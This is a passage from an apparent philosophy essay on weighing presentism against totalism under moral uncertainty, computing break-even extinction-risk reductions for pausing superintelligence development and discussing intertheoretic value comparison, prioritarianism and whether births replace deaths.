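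A constant rate does not have to be one to one, and one rival version of presentism would naturally use a different unit. It values the average welfare of the people alive now, not their total welfare. The number of people alive at the time of a choice is the same under every option, so in any one choice this view gives the same ranking and ratios as presentism. But its values, written as averages, are 8.2 billion times smaller. If we took those numbers at face value, a person with 1% credence in totalism would favour the 90-day pause for any reduction in extinction risk above about 1 in 4.6 million, just as a convinced totalist would. We don't have to take them at face value, but the rankings and ratios give no reason to prefer the larger numbers.

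### When extra years are worth less

The rate is not constant if a person-affecting theory values very long lives differently from totalism. In his simplest model, Bostrom counts a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. But he notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he adds a model in which extra years are worth less the longer a life has already been.

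The square root is a simple curve of this kind. A person with 40 years left who values them at their square root would risk immediate death on a coin toss only if winning left them with more than 160 years. Suppose a person-affecting theory uses this curve for people's remaining years, while totalism counts every year equally. The exchange rate then depends on which change in a living person's life we assume to be equally valuable on both theories.

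The table's baseline is one extra year on top of 40, the rate at which the earlier figures for Safe, Risky and the pause are assumed to be correct. In the other rows, every person-affecting value grows in proportion to the rate.

| Change assumed to have equal value on both theories | Years on totalism per person-affecting unit | Credence in totalism needed to choose Safe | Break-even risk reduction for the pause, at 1% credence in totalism |
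|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 41 years | 12.7 | 1% | 1 in 46,000 |
| 40 to 80 years | 15.3 | 1.2% | 1 in 39,000 |
| 40 to 1,400 years | 43.7 | 3.4% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1,400 to 1,401 years | 74.8 | 5.6% | 1 in 8,400 |

Going from 40 to 1,400 years is a gain of 1,360 on totalism but only about 31 on the square-root curve. Making those gains equal requires a person-affecting unit 3.4 times as large as the one we get from a single extra year. Using very long lives to set the scale therefore gives the person-affecting view more weight.

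This factor of 3.4 changes the choice for someone with 2% credence in totalism, who should choose Safe if one extra year sets the scale and Risky if the jump to 1,400 years does. The case for the pause is less sensitive to the scale. Someone with 1% credence in totalism supported the pause under all nine combinations of starting risk and safety progress considered earlier, and at the higher rate she still supports it under eight of them.

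The factor would be much larger if we started from people close to death. If we set the rate by giving one more day to someone who would otherwise die now, the square-root curve puts it at only about 0.05 to 1, which is 240 times lower than the rate for an extra year on top of 40. At that rate, the person-affecting theory would hardly matter. But the curve is extremely steep near zero, so it is a poor guide to the value of someone's last day.

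Bostrom's own curves are gentler than a square root, which is a power of 0.5. He uses powers of 0.85, 0.74 and 0.65, drawing on studies of how people value length of life. Applied to plain years, these reduce the factor of 3.4 to about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4. His main version uses a power of 0.74, discounts future years by 3% a year and assumes that life is twice as good after a successful launch. A typical person's remaining life is then worth about 18 discounted years without superintelligence and 65 with it, so the curve covers a much shorter range and the factor falls to about 1.2. These variants are a minor problem for the shared scale unless a person's credence in totalism is already close to the threshold.

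### Extra weight for people who are worse off

Bostrom distinguishes the diminishing value of extra years, which concerns how much a person benefits, from prioritarianism, which concerns how much that benefit matters morally. A hundred-dollar bill usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Even if the rich person would benefit just as much, because they have run out of cash and need a taxi home, a prioritarian still thinks it better for the poor person to have the money.

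He expects this extra weight to favour launching superintelligence sooner, because poor, old and sick people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and the old and sick also have less time to wait for a safer one. If a prioritarian presentist gives double weight to people who would die during the 90-day pause, her break-even risk reduction rises from 0.19% to 0.37%. For someone with 99% credence in her view and 1% in totalism, it rises from 1 in 46,000 to about 1 in 23,000, if the theories agree about people with average weight.

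How the rate varies depends on what makes someone badly off. The case of Annie and Betty assumes that people are better off the longer their whole lives are. If we instead count only remaining years, both the 16-year-olds and the 64-year-olds start from zero, because they will die now without the drug. Nine more years are then worth 3 prioritarian units at either age, so the exchange rate is 3 to 1 for both groups. But the contradiction returns if the drug gives some patients 25 more years, because their rate is 5 to 1.

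A third possibility is to count people as better off the more years they have already had. Bostrom finds this implausible. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because she has had fewer years.

The exchange rate varies most on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, according to which years beyond about 70 add little to a life. Going from 70 to 1,400 years would be worth almost nothing on this view but 1,330 years on totalism. If we made these values equal, the person-affecting theory would dominate nearly every decision. Setting the scale this way would be absurd, because the two theories plainly disagree about the value of these years. Bostrom rejects the full cup view anyway, arguing that extra years seem less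 valuable in old age mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

### If totalism uses the same curve

If extra years bring diminishing benefits to the people who live them, totalism should reflect this too, because it adds up welfare, not years. One extra year on top of 40 is then worth about 0.08 on both theories, and going from 40 to 1,400 years is worth about 31 on both. The exchange rate between the theories is again constant, though still not necessarily one to one.

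The shared curve can also change how much a future life is worth relative to a present one. The calculations for the pause counted every life as one unit, but Greaves and Ord's 70 trillion future people live for only 100 years each. If living people could expect 1,400 years, a future life would be worth a fourteenth of a present one if every year counted equally, and about a quarter on the square-root curve. With a one-to-one exchange rate and 1% credence in totalism, the break-even risk reduction would be about 1 in 3,800 without the curve and 1 in 13,000 with it, so diminishing value can strengthen the case for delay. If the 70 trillion future people lived just as long as present ones, the curve would reduce the value of every life in the same proportion and leave the break-even point at 1 in 46,000.

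Priority for the worse off is harder to share. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare without extra weights, so a totalist who introduces them has moved to a different theory. There are then four theories to consider:

| | Equal weight for equal benefits | Extra weight for the worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | Presentism | Prioritarian presentism |
| Everyone who ever lives counts | Totalism | Prioritarian totalism |

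If both theories in the right-hand column use the same weights, the exchange rate between the theories within each column is constant for choices that affect only living people. The rate between theories in different columns varies from person to person, as it did for Annie and Betty. Someone who is unsure between totalism and prioritarian presentism therefore has to decide whose lives to use to set the rate.

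MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing one's credence among many versions of prioritarianism with units of different sizes. They think a version that values a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country about as much as utilitarianism does deserves much more credence than one that values it a million times as much. This seems sensible, because people have some sense of what an ordinary year is worth and almost none of what a 1,400-year life would be worth. The starting point is still somewhat vague, since a typical person might have 20 or 60 years left. On the square-root curve, these figures give rates of about 9 and 16 to 1, so the credence in totalism needed to choose Safe is between 0.7% and 1.2%.

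## A moral view that can change in two ways

Versions of prioritarianism can have units of different sizes only if two theories can agree about every choice and still differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues defend this possibility with another story about Sophie, the woman who wasn't sure whether to eat chicken. Sophie first believes that everyone's welfare has value, and that her relationships with her family and friends give their welfare extra value. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare is equally valuable.

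She could have got there in two ways. Perhaps she decided that relationships add nothing, so strangers matter as much as she always thought and her family matters less. MacAskill and colleagues call this view Benthamite utilitarianism. Or perhaps she decided that she should "be a brother to all", so her family matters as much as ever and strangers matter more. They call this kinship utilitarianism. Their story includes no numbers, but we can suppose that Sophie originally valued her brother's welfare ten times as much as a stranger's.

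| | Her brother | A stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie's original view | 10 | 1 |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | 1 | 1 |
| Kinship utilitarianism | 10 | 10 |

On both new theories, Sophie should save two strangers rather than her brother. Saving the strangers is better by 1 on Benthamite utilitarianism and by 10 on kinship utilitarianism, and every other difference in value is also ten times larger on kinship utilitarianism. Kinship utilitarianism is therefore an amplified version of Benthamite utilitarianism.

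Someone certain of either theory could ignore this. But suppose Sophie has 20% credence in utilitarianism and 80% in a theory on which breaking a certain promise is 3 units worse than keeping it. Breaking the promise would give strangers 5 units of welfare. The expected loss from breaking it is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If her utilitarianism is Benthamite, the expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so she should keep the promise. If it is the kinship version, the expected gain is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so she should break the promise.

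### Is there really a difference?

The reason MacAskill and colleagues develop most fully is about how each theory explains why an act is wrong. On Benthamite utilitarianism, killing someone is wrong because it reduces the welfare in the world. On kinship utilitarianism, it is also wrong because it violates an obligation that comes from a special relationship. Doing two wrong things is worse than doing one of them, so killing is a more serious wrong on the kinship theory.

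Different feelings are also appropriate to the two changes of mind. Sophie could reasonably be disappointed to learn that her brother matters no more than anyone else, whereas the kinship theory might give her a sense of connection with people she has never met. She may also find one theory more believable, either because downgrading her family seems abhorrent or because she finds it mysterious that relationships could add value to anyone's welfare.

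In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, Ursula used to think that harmful acts were ten times as wrong as harmful omissions, and now thinks they are equally wrong. If she now thinks omissions are worse than she used to, she might be horrified that by letting people die, she has been doing things as bad as murder all her life. If she now thinks acts are less bad, she might blame killers less.

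Sceptics can accept these stories and still deny that they compare amounts of value. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) quotes Edward Gracely on total utilitarianism and a person-affecting form of it. Gracely asks whether a small loss on the person-affecting theory is more or less important than a large loss of uncreated lives on the total theory. He can't see how anyone could answer, because there is "no abstract scale of 'wrongness' outside of the rank provided within a theory."

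On this view, much of the evidence from Sophie's case is circular. Two wrongs are worse than one if the wrong both theories recognise is equally serious on each, but saying it is equally serious already compares the theories. Disappointment is appropriate only if Sophie's brother has lost some value. Her decision about the promise depends on how each version of utilitarianism compares with the rival theory. MacAskill and colleagues themselves say they don't yet know which of these differences explain comparisons between theories and which merely follow from them.

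Sophie's original view is harder for the sceptic to explain away. It gave values to both her brother and strangers, and each new theory keeps one of those values and changes the other. The sceptic has to say that Sophie is confused if she thinks she has changed her mind about her brother but not about strangers, which is hard to believe. But her case supports talk of stronger and weaker theories mainly for people who, like Sophie, start from a settled view.

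### Two versions of presentism and two of totalism

Presentists can disagree with totalists in two ways as well. One presentist gives Ann's welfare exactly the value that a totalist gives it, but thinks that the welfare of people who may never exist lacks this value. She disagrees with the totalist only about those possible people, so the agreement premise is true for her.

Another presentist thinks that existing people have a special claim on us, which totalists miss because they treat Ann as one of trillions of places where welfare might occur. This presentist thinks Ann's welfare counts for k times as much as it does on totalism, where k is greater than 1. If she is right about how her view differs from totalism, the agreement premise is false. Yet the two presentists would make the same choice in every case if they were certain of their views.

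The special claim differs from Sophie's relationships, which added value to welfare that was valuable anyway. If the claim worked like that, future people's welfare would keep its ordinary value, and the theory would be a version of totalism on which a living person counts k times as much as a future person. Someone who was certain of that theory, with k at 100, should still favour the 90-day pause for any risk reduction above about 1 in 46,000. To remain a presentist, she has to hold that welfare gives us no reasons without the special claim, and that with it the reasons are k times as strong as totalists think. Frick's conditional reasons have this structure, though they could have any strength.

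Totalism has two versions too, since a totalist can think that nobody has a special claim or that everyone who will ever live has one. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about an objection from the philosophers Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel, who hold that utilitarians deny people the dignity that only rights can confer. A utilitarian can think that nobody has rights, or that people have a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved. Both versions of utilitarianism rank every option the same way, but the objection applies only to the version without rights.

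| Value of a unit of welfare | Living person | Future person |
|---|---|---|
| Plain presentism | 1 | 0 |
| Claim-based presentism | k | 0 |
| Plain totalism | 1 | 1 |
| Claim-based totalism | k | k |

The agreement premise is true of the two plain theories and of the two claim-based ones. It fails for someone who is unsure between claim-based presentism and plain totalism. If she became a totalist, she would have to conclude that Ann matters less than she had believed.

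People tempted by totalism can often tell which version tempts them. Some find it arbitrary that a person's claim on us should depend on when she was born, and they are extending that claim to future people, while others think a simpler theory would have no special claims, and they are taking Ann's claim away.

### How far the premise can fail

The break-even formula for the pause counted a living person equally on both theories. To allow for k, let m be the average weight of a living person across the two theories:

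m = c + (1 − c)k

where c is again the person's credence in totalism. With D deaths from the delay, P people alive and N future people, the pause is better when

risk reduction > Dm / (cN + Pm)

| k | 1% credence in totalism | 10% credence | 50% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 460,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 10 | 1 in 5,200 (0.02%) | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 420,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 46,000 |
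| 1,000 | 1 in 580 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,100 |

The figure of 1 in 46,000 appears twice for a reason. The break-even point depends only on how much a living person's life counts relative to a future one, which is m/c, or

1 + k × (1 − c)/c

The fraction (1 − c)/c is the odds against totalism. Those odds are 99 to 1 at a credence of 1%, so the ratio is 100 when k is 1. At a credence of 50% the odds are even, and the ratio is 101 when k is 100. Giving living people a hundred times the weight therefore has almost the same effect as cutting one's credence in totalism from 50% to 1%. A person who accepts that a 1% credence is enough to support a particular pause can't reject that pause at a credence of 50% just because k might be 100.

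So the argument for delay doesn't need the agreement premise to be exactly true. How far the premise can be from true depends on how much the pause would achieve. For each of the six cases in which a convinced presentist would oppose the pause, the next table gives the largest k at which an uncertain person should still support it.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk from research | Reduction from the pause (percentage points) | Largest k at 1% credence in totalism | Largest k at 50% credence |
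|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.0025 | 1.1 | 110 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.012 | 6 | 610 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.026 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.049 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.13 | 190 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.16 | 460 | 45,000 |

If someone has 1% credence in totalism and thinks that the risk is low and safety research is slow, the premise has to be nearly exact for the verdict to hold. If she instead thinks the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the premise can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred without changing the verdict. For someone with 50% credence in each theory, an error of a factor of a hundred never changes the verdict in these cases.

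The figures for 1% also assume that all her credence in totalism goes to the plain version. Suppose k is 100 and she gives half of that credence to claim-based totalism, on which every future person counts for 100 too. Her break-even point then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 24,000. If she gives it only a tenth, the break-even point is still about 1 in 5,600. So a large k undermines the case for delay only if she is fairly confident that future people could not have the claim that makes living people count for so much.

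### A scale that every theory shares

According to the account MacAskill and colleagues defend, it makes sense to ask what k is because choiceworthiness resembles mass. Philosophers of physics disagree about whether a world in which everything had twice its actual mass would differ from ours. Comparativists think the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object being more massive than another. Doubling every mass changes none of these relations, so they think the two worlds are the same. Absolutists think each object has some amount of mass in itself and the relations follow from these amounts, so they think the worlds differ.

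Gracely's remark about ranks is comparativism applied to ethics. MacAskill and colleagues adapt an absolutist account by the philosopher Brent Mundy, which treats amounts of mass as abstract properties that exist whether or not any object has them. If amounts of choiceworthiness are like this, we can compare the amount that helping Ann has if presentism is true with the amount it has if totalism is true. They add that we already make similar comparisons when we say something is better than it used to be, or better than we thought it was.

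A drawback of absolutism is that it requires abstract moral properties, though MacAskill and colleagues think that anyone who believes in moral facts should not find these much harder to accept. Tarsney objected that two people could have the same credences in the same theories, except that each of one person's theories is an amplified version of the other person's. It's hard to see how either could tell which of them was right. This puzzle doesn't affect the decision about a pause, because amplifying presentism and totalism by the same factor leaves k and every break-even point unchanged.

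The more serious limitation is that the scale defines k but doesn't determine its value. On this account, each value of k belongs to a different version of presentism, and a person has to divide her credence among them. MacAskill and colleagues recommend dividing it the way we choose between any moral theories, using intuitions about cases and more theoretical arguments. They also appeal to epistemic conservatism, the idea that people should change their beliefs as little as new evidence allows. Sophie has reasons to adopt the Benthamite theory or the kinship theory, but none to adopt a version on which strangers matter a million times as much as she thought. This seems to be the right method, although nobody can check the resulting value of k by measurement.

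### Very strong versions of a theory

A little credence in a very strong version of presentism can change the verdict on the pause, as it could with Safe and Risky. If a person with 1% credence in totalism gives one ten-thousandth of her credence in presentism to a version in which k is a million, her break-even point rises from 1 in 46,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

Ross discussed theories so extreme that they dominate every expected value. He suggested that we should give them at most an infinitesimal credence, one smaller than every ordinary positive number. MacAskill and colleagues reject this advice. Having no credence in a theory means being certain that no evidence could ever support it, but we can imagine such evidence. For example, all our intellectual peers might accept the theory after long reflection. Infinitesimal credences don't fit standard probability theory, and even if they did,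 we would be overconfident to assign them to absolutist theories that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held.

They are discussing theories on which some acts are infinitely wrong. The case against a merely enormous k is weaker still, since a large finite number does not make a theory incoherent. One can keep a little credence in extreme versions without letting them decide the matter, as long as one treats both theories alike. If totalism also gets a version a million times as strong, with the same one ten-thousandth share, both theories become about 101 times as strong on average. The factors cancel, and the break-even point returns to 1 in 46,000.

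Treating them alike is reasonable if the extreme versions come from a general worry that everything might matter far more than we think, but not if the reason for a large k applies only to living people, as the special claim is supposed to. But people who believe in such a claim would struggle to explain why it should multiply the value of Ann's welfare by a million.

### Working back from a decision

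Another way to find k is to derive exchange rates from judgements about rational choice, as Ross proposes. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory that favours option A and 90% in one that favours option B, and it would be right for her to choose A. Then A's advantage on the less likely theory must be at least nine times B's advantage on the other.

The choice between Safe and Risky can measure k in this way. With Greaves and Ord's figures, totalism's stake is 99 times the presentist one when k is 1, so a person who is indifferent between the options at a credence of c has

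k = 99c / (1 − c)

If she thinks Safe becomes the better choice once her credence in totalism reaches 10%, her k is 11. With a credence of only 1%, she should then support the 90-day pause if it lowers the risk by more than about 1 in 4,700. If she would choose Safe only once her credence reaches 50%, her k is 99, and at the same 1% credence the pause has to lower the risk by more than about 1 in 1,000.

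MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. They describe Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending her money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of it to the global poor. It seems right for her to give, but only because we can already see that much more is at stake on Singer's view. Our judgement about what Kate should do depends on this comparison of stakes, so it can't be what makes the comparison true.

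That objection leaves open whether such judgements can be evidence for a comparison, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a room's temperature without making the room warm. But few people have a reliable judgement about Safe and Risky to start from, as Hedden complained. Nor can anyone start from a judgement about the pause itself, since the argument is supposed to establish that judgement. Ross's method is probably most useful as a check on consistency. A person who refuses to choose Safe below 50% credence in totalism can't also claim that a 1% credence makes a tiny reduction in risk worth 90 days of delay.

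In more recent work, Ross allows for more than one reasonable answer. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross propose that permissible options are those that maximise expected utility relative to permissible preferences. They propose this partly because they think the dominant views about choosing under evaluative uncertainty are too demanding. If a person may reasonably prefer to weigh Ann's welfare by any k from 1 to 100, then someone with 1% credence in totalism could either support or oppose a pause that lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000. The argument for delay would then show that she may favour the pause, but not that she ought to.

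### Comparisons that come from deliberation

Riedener thinks that sceptics like Gracely are asking three questions at once: what a comparison between theories means, whether any comparisons are true, and what makes them true. His answer to the first, which is close to Ross's, is that a comparison is a fact about how good a person's options are in light of her uncertainty about which theory is right. For a person with equal credence in presentism and totalism, a k of 10 means that an option is exactly neutral when it gives Ann one more good year if presentism is true and ten fewer if totalism is true.

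Kate's case doesn't refute this, because Riedener has a separate account, constructivism, of what makes such facts true. On this account, comparisons depend on people who are morally uncertain. They are the results of an ideal deliberation, governed by norms for forming and revising beliefs, about what a person ought to do given her uncertainty. Riedener sees no reason why the universe should contain facts about how valuable things would be if a false theory were true, and constructivism doesn't require any.

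Under constructivism, people still can't choose k to suit themselves, because their deliberation has to follow norms that they didn't invent. Riedener criticises a more subjective view, on which comparisons depend entirely on the person who makes them. On that view, someone could decide on a whim that pleasure would be 113.27 times as valuable if beauty also had value, and nobody would have grounds to criticise her.

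Epistemic conservatism is one candidate for such a norm. Suppose Maya has always been sure how much Ann matters and now begins to wonder whether future people count too. The smallest change to her beliefs leaves Ann's value unchanged, so k is 1 and the agreement premise is true for her. But suppose Leo has always been a totalist and becomes convinced he has probably overlooked a special claim of living people. The smallest change to his beliefs keeps the value that totalism gives Ann and gives her more value on his new theory, so k is above 1.

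If Maya and Leo both end up with 1% credence in totalism and Leo's k is 100, she should support a pause that lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 and he should oppose it. They now have the same credences in totalism and presentism, and they disagree about the pause only because they started with different moral views. That would be hard to accept if k measured something in the world that both were trying to discover. It is less strange if comparisons exist only to help uncertain people decide, but it makes the argument for delay a poor basis for a law, since legislators have no moral history in common.

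Philosophers also disagree about whether already believing something is in itself a reason to go on believing it. Riedener mentions that it might be for moral beliefs, because if people have some fallible ability to detect moral truths, their existing beliefs are evidence. But then Maya's and Leo's existing beliefs are both evidence about the same question, and each should move some way towards the other's value of k.

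### Doing without theories

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that people could maximise expected value without comparing moral theories. On her method, people divide their credence among normative hypotheses that are narrower than whole moral theories. For instance, someone might have 99% credence that a good year for a person who may never exist is worth nothing, and 1% credence that it is worth as much as a good year for Ann. The expected value of the possible person's year is then a hundredth of the value of Ann's, which gives the same break-even point of 1 in 46,000.

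The factor k disappears only because both hypotheses measure everything in Ann's years, which is the agreement premise in another form. A person who suspects that living people have a special claim is also unsure how much Ann's years are worth, and she can't express that doubt when Ann's years are the unit. As Aboodi argues in reply to Carr, the problem of justifying a comparison of values isn't specific to theories, so it remains when we replace theories with hypotheses.

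Aboodi thinks people can still use Carr's method if, like Inti, they have evidence for the comparison. Someone who also has doubts about Ann could look for that evidence in her own view of promises, if she has one. She could ask how serious a promise she should break to give Ann one more year, first assuming that living people have a special claim and then assuming that they don't. If the answer is the same, k is 1. If she should break a promise ten times as serious on the first assumption, k is about 10.

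## A death that is followed by a birth

One more year of life for Ann is easy to value if it changes nobody else's life. But the main harm of delaying AI is that people die, and a death can affect who is born afterwards. Suppose Ann has 40 good years left but dies today, and a couple moves into her house and has a child, Ben, whom they would not otherwise have had. Ben lives for 80 good years.

| | Ann's remaining years | Ben's years | Presentism | Totalism |
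|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann lives | 40 | never exists | 40 | 40 |
| Ann dies and Ben is born | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Ann's death is a loss of 40 on presentism and a gain of 40 on totalism, even though a year of her life has the same value on both. So two people can accept the agreement premise and still disagree about whether a death made the world worse.

### Can one life replace another?

Peter Singer raised this problem in *Practical Ethics* (1979) while discussing farm animals. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy hen and raises another that would not otherwise have lived, total happiness need not fall. Singer thought this might excuse killing animals that have no sense of their own future. He argued that people are different because they want to go on living, and death frustrates that desire.

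The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that new wants can replace old ones, since a new person will also have wants that life can satisfy. Singer answered that creating a want and then satisfying it is like taking on and repaying a debt, which leaves nobody better off. Singer's answer protects Ann, but a totalist can't use it, because it implies that a future full of satisfied wants adds nothing, and extinction then loses most of its importance.

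A better reply for totalists is that deaths rarely cause births. In 2025, 63 million people died and 132 million were born (Ritchie and Mathieu 2023, *How many people die and how many are born each year?*). That is about two births for each death, but nearly all of those babies would have been born anyway. A totalist sets a birth against a death only if the death caused it. Otherwise, Ann's death is a loss of 40 on both theories. If Ann can be saved and Ben born too, that is better still, at 120.

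Totalists can also point to the grief and fear that deaths cause, or accept a rule against killing alongside their theory of value. The rule doesn't help much here, because a government that slows AI is letting people die whom new treatments might have saved, not killing them.

Many people will want to say more directly that Ann's years matter more than Ben's. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky writes a dialogue between a utilitarian version of himself and a non-utilitarian one, who denies that making someone's existence more likely benefits that person. Karnofsky ends up sympathising with both. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, examines two theories meant to give existing lives this priority.

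On a critical-level theory with a level of 30 good years, Ben's life adds only 80 − 30 = 50, so Ann's death is a net gain of 10. It becomes a net loss only if the critical level is above 40. In an example from Arrhenius, a couple's child would live for 80 good years as an only child. If the couple had a second child, the first would live for only 41 good years and the second for 80. With a critical level of 40, they should have the second child, because the total would be (41 − 40) + (80 − 40) = 41 instead of 80 − 40 = 40.

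Raising the level gives the answer most people want, but then adding lives with 40 very good years makes the world worse. Adding enough of them would be worse than adding any given population of people in agony, which Arrhenius finds utterly counterintuitive. He also reports Krister Bykvist's suggestion that our intuitions about the couple come from the duties parents owe to children they already have. If so, we can learn little about AI policy from those intuitions.

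On the other theory, which Arrhenius calls comparativism, an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. This doesn't apply to Ben if he never exists. Suppose each unit of welfare that someone loses in this way adds one unit of harm to the loss itself. Ann's death then counts as a loss of 80 instead of 40, which Ben's life exactly offsets. In a choice between two options, this is equivalent to counting gains and losses twice for everyone who exists under both.

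Comparativism makes replacement harder without ruling it out. In Arrhenius's example, ten people can have 10 units of welfare each, for a total of 100, or they can have 1 unit each and share the world with 200 others who also have 1. In the second outcome, total welfare is 210 and the harm to the original ten is 90. Subtracting the harm leaves 120, so the second outcome still ranks higher. Any finite weight on harm has the same problem if there are enough new people. An infinite weight avoids it, but then a pinprick to one existing person could outweigh the quality of countless future lives.

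### Fourteen lives in place of one

Arrhenius's main case is about longer lives. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. If every year of life is equally good, totalism implies that the two outcomes are equally good.

The theories differ much more if people could live for 1,400 years after a successful launch, as Bostrom estimates. Suppose the Earth can support only a limited number of people at once, so that Ann's survival keeps someone else from being born.

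| Use of one place on Earth for 1,400 years | Presentism | Totalism |
|---|---|---|
| Ann lives for 1,400 years | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Ann lives for 100 years, followed by 13 other people who live for 100 years each | 100 | 1,400 |

If Ann doesn't get the longer life, she loses 93% of the years she could have had, but on totalism nothing is lost. So in a full world, a totalist might not count the deaths that a delay causes as a loss.

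The world is not full yet. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports the United Nations' projection that the population will peak at just under 10.3 billion in 2084. It is expected to peak because people are having fewer children, so Ann does not have to die for someone else to be born. But the projection doesn't account for a cure for ageing. If about 135 million people were born every year and lived for 1,400 years on average, the population would pass 20 billion within a century and eventually approach 190 billion. Governments might well limit births before then.

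Let r be the share of the lost years that extra births make up. The cost of the pause is still D on presentism but only D(1 − r) on totalism. Extinction still costs all 8.2 billion present lives on both, because nobody follows. The pause is therefore better when

risk reduction > D(1 − cr) / (P + cN)

| Share of lost years replaced | 1% credence in totalism | 50% credence | Convinced totalist |
|---|---|---|---|
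| None | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 4.6 million |
| Half | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 9.2 million |
| All | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 4.6 million | any reduction |

Replacement always strengthens the case for a 90-day pause, but hardly at all for someone with 1% credence in totalism. Her other 99% is in presentism, on which the deaths are just as bad with replacement as without it. If r is above 1, as it is for Ann and Ben, a convinced totalist should welcome the delay even if it does nothing for safety. Most people would probably treat that as an objection to totalism rather than a reason to slow down AI.

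### Why a death can't be the unit

We can't set the shared scale by treating a present person's death as equally bad on both theories. In Ann and Ben's case, Ann's death is bad on presentism and good on totalism, and no positive exchange rate can make those values equal. If other people's lives exactly replace the years she loses, her death has zero value on totalism, so it can't define a unit.

Partial replacement is more likely to mislead us because it gives an answer that looks usable. Suppose births replace half of the lost years. If we insist that the death is equally bad on both theories, a year of Ann's life must count for half as much on presentism as on totalism. At 1% credence in totalism, the break-even point for the pause would then be about 1 in 92,000 instead of 1 in 47,000. Birth rates would have changed how much Ann's welfare matters on presentism, which makes no sense.

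"A year of a present person's welfare, all else equal" avoids this, as long as "all else equal" means that the same people exist. Both theories then value the same change in the same life and nothing else. A death that affected nobody else could also work, since it would be the loss of 40 such years.

Perhaps no real event leaves everyone else unaffected. The unit still works, because the comparison only requires both theories to assign a value to the imagined change. But we go wrong if we apply the unit to real deaths without asking what else they change. The earlier calculations for the pause counted each death as one unit on both theories, and so assumed r is zero.

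### People born during a 20-year pause

About 33 million people are born in any 90 days, too few to affect the calculations much. In a much longer pause, it matters who counts as a present person. Ritchie and Mathieu report that annual births should stay at around 135 million for the next two decades, so about 2.7 billion people would be born during a 20-year pause. If deaths stayed at 63 million a year, 1.26 billion people would die, and the pause would end with a population of about 9.6 billion, more than a quarter of them born since it began.

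On presentism, the 2.7 billion people born during the pause don't count when governments decide whether to begin it. If AI could have prevented every death during the pause, the pause has to lower extinction risk by about 15 percentage points to be worthwhile (1.26 billion deaths divided by 8.2 billion people). Counting those born during the pause among the people with something to lose would reduce this to about 12 points. For someone with 1% credence in totalism, the figure is only 0.18 points.

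Necessitarianism excludes almost all the newcomers, because people would have different children with a pause than without one. Apart from roughly 100 million babies already on the way, hardly anyone born during the pause would also have been born without it. So necessitarianism gives nearly the same answer as presentism, about 15 points.

Some philosophers instead count only people who actually exist at some point. If we treat never existing as having zero welfare, this makes the value of a pause depend on whether governments choose it. Suppose that under either policy humanity survives and 2.7 billion people are born over the 20 years, but not the same people, and again count each life as one unit. If governments choose the pause, the people born during it are actual, and their lives outweigh the 1.26 billion deaths by 1.44 billion. If governments launch AI at once, a different 2.7 billion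 are actual, and launching is better by 3.96 billion. Whichever policy governments choose turns out better, so this view can't help them decide between the two.

A defender could avoid this result with an argument by John Broome, which Arrhenius quotes. Broome argues that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. If he is right, the newcomers' happy lives don't count in favour of either policy, and the view agrees with presentism about the pause.

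Presentism has its own difficulty with time, because the group of present people keeps changing. Suppose governments can extend the pause by a twenty-first year, which would lead to 63 million more deaths, nearly all among people alive today. If presentists judge the extension today, they count only the 6.9 billion people alive now who will still be alive when the extra year begins, so the year must lower the risk by about 0.91 percentage points to be justified. If they judge it when the twenty years are up, they count all 9.6 billion people then alive, and a reduction of 0.65 points is enough. So if the extra year would lower the risk by 0.8 points, presentists should plan now to end the pause after twenty years, but should extend it when that time comes.

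Bostrom notices a related danger, that a pause might never end. If those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades, and their successors may have their own reasons to wait.

Ann is alive now, she will have existed whatever governments choose, and she is actual, so a year of her life counts on all of these views and can still serve as the unit. The disagreement about the 2.7 billion affects only how many such units are at stake.

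### Happy lives and miserable ones

Presentism and necessitarianism both imply that we have no reason to avoid creating people whose lives would be miserable. Few people believe this, and many are drawn instead to the procreation asymmetry that Frick defends, which counts future misery but not future happiness. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) develops the asymmetry into theories that also cover uncertain choices.

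For a choice between two options, Thomas divides the difference in expected welfare into three parts. "Necessary" is the difference for people who exist under both options. "Bad" is the difference due to people who exist under only one option and have bad lives, and "good" is the same for people with good lives. The theories combine these parts in different ways:

- Totalism: necessary + bad + good
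- Harm minimisation: necessary + bad
- Thomas's "narrow, hard" view: necessary + (bad offset by good)
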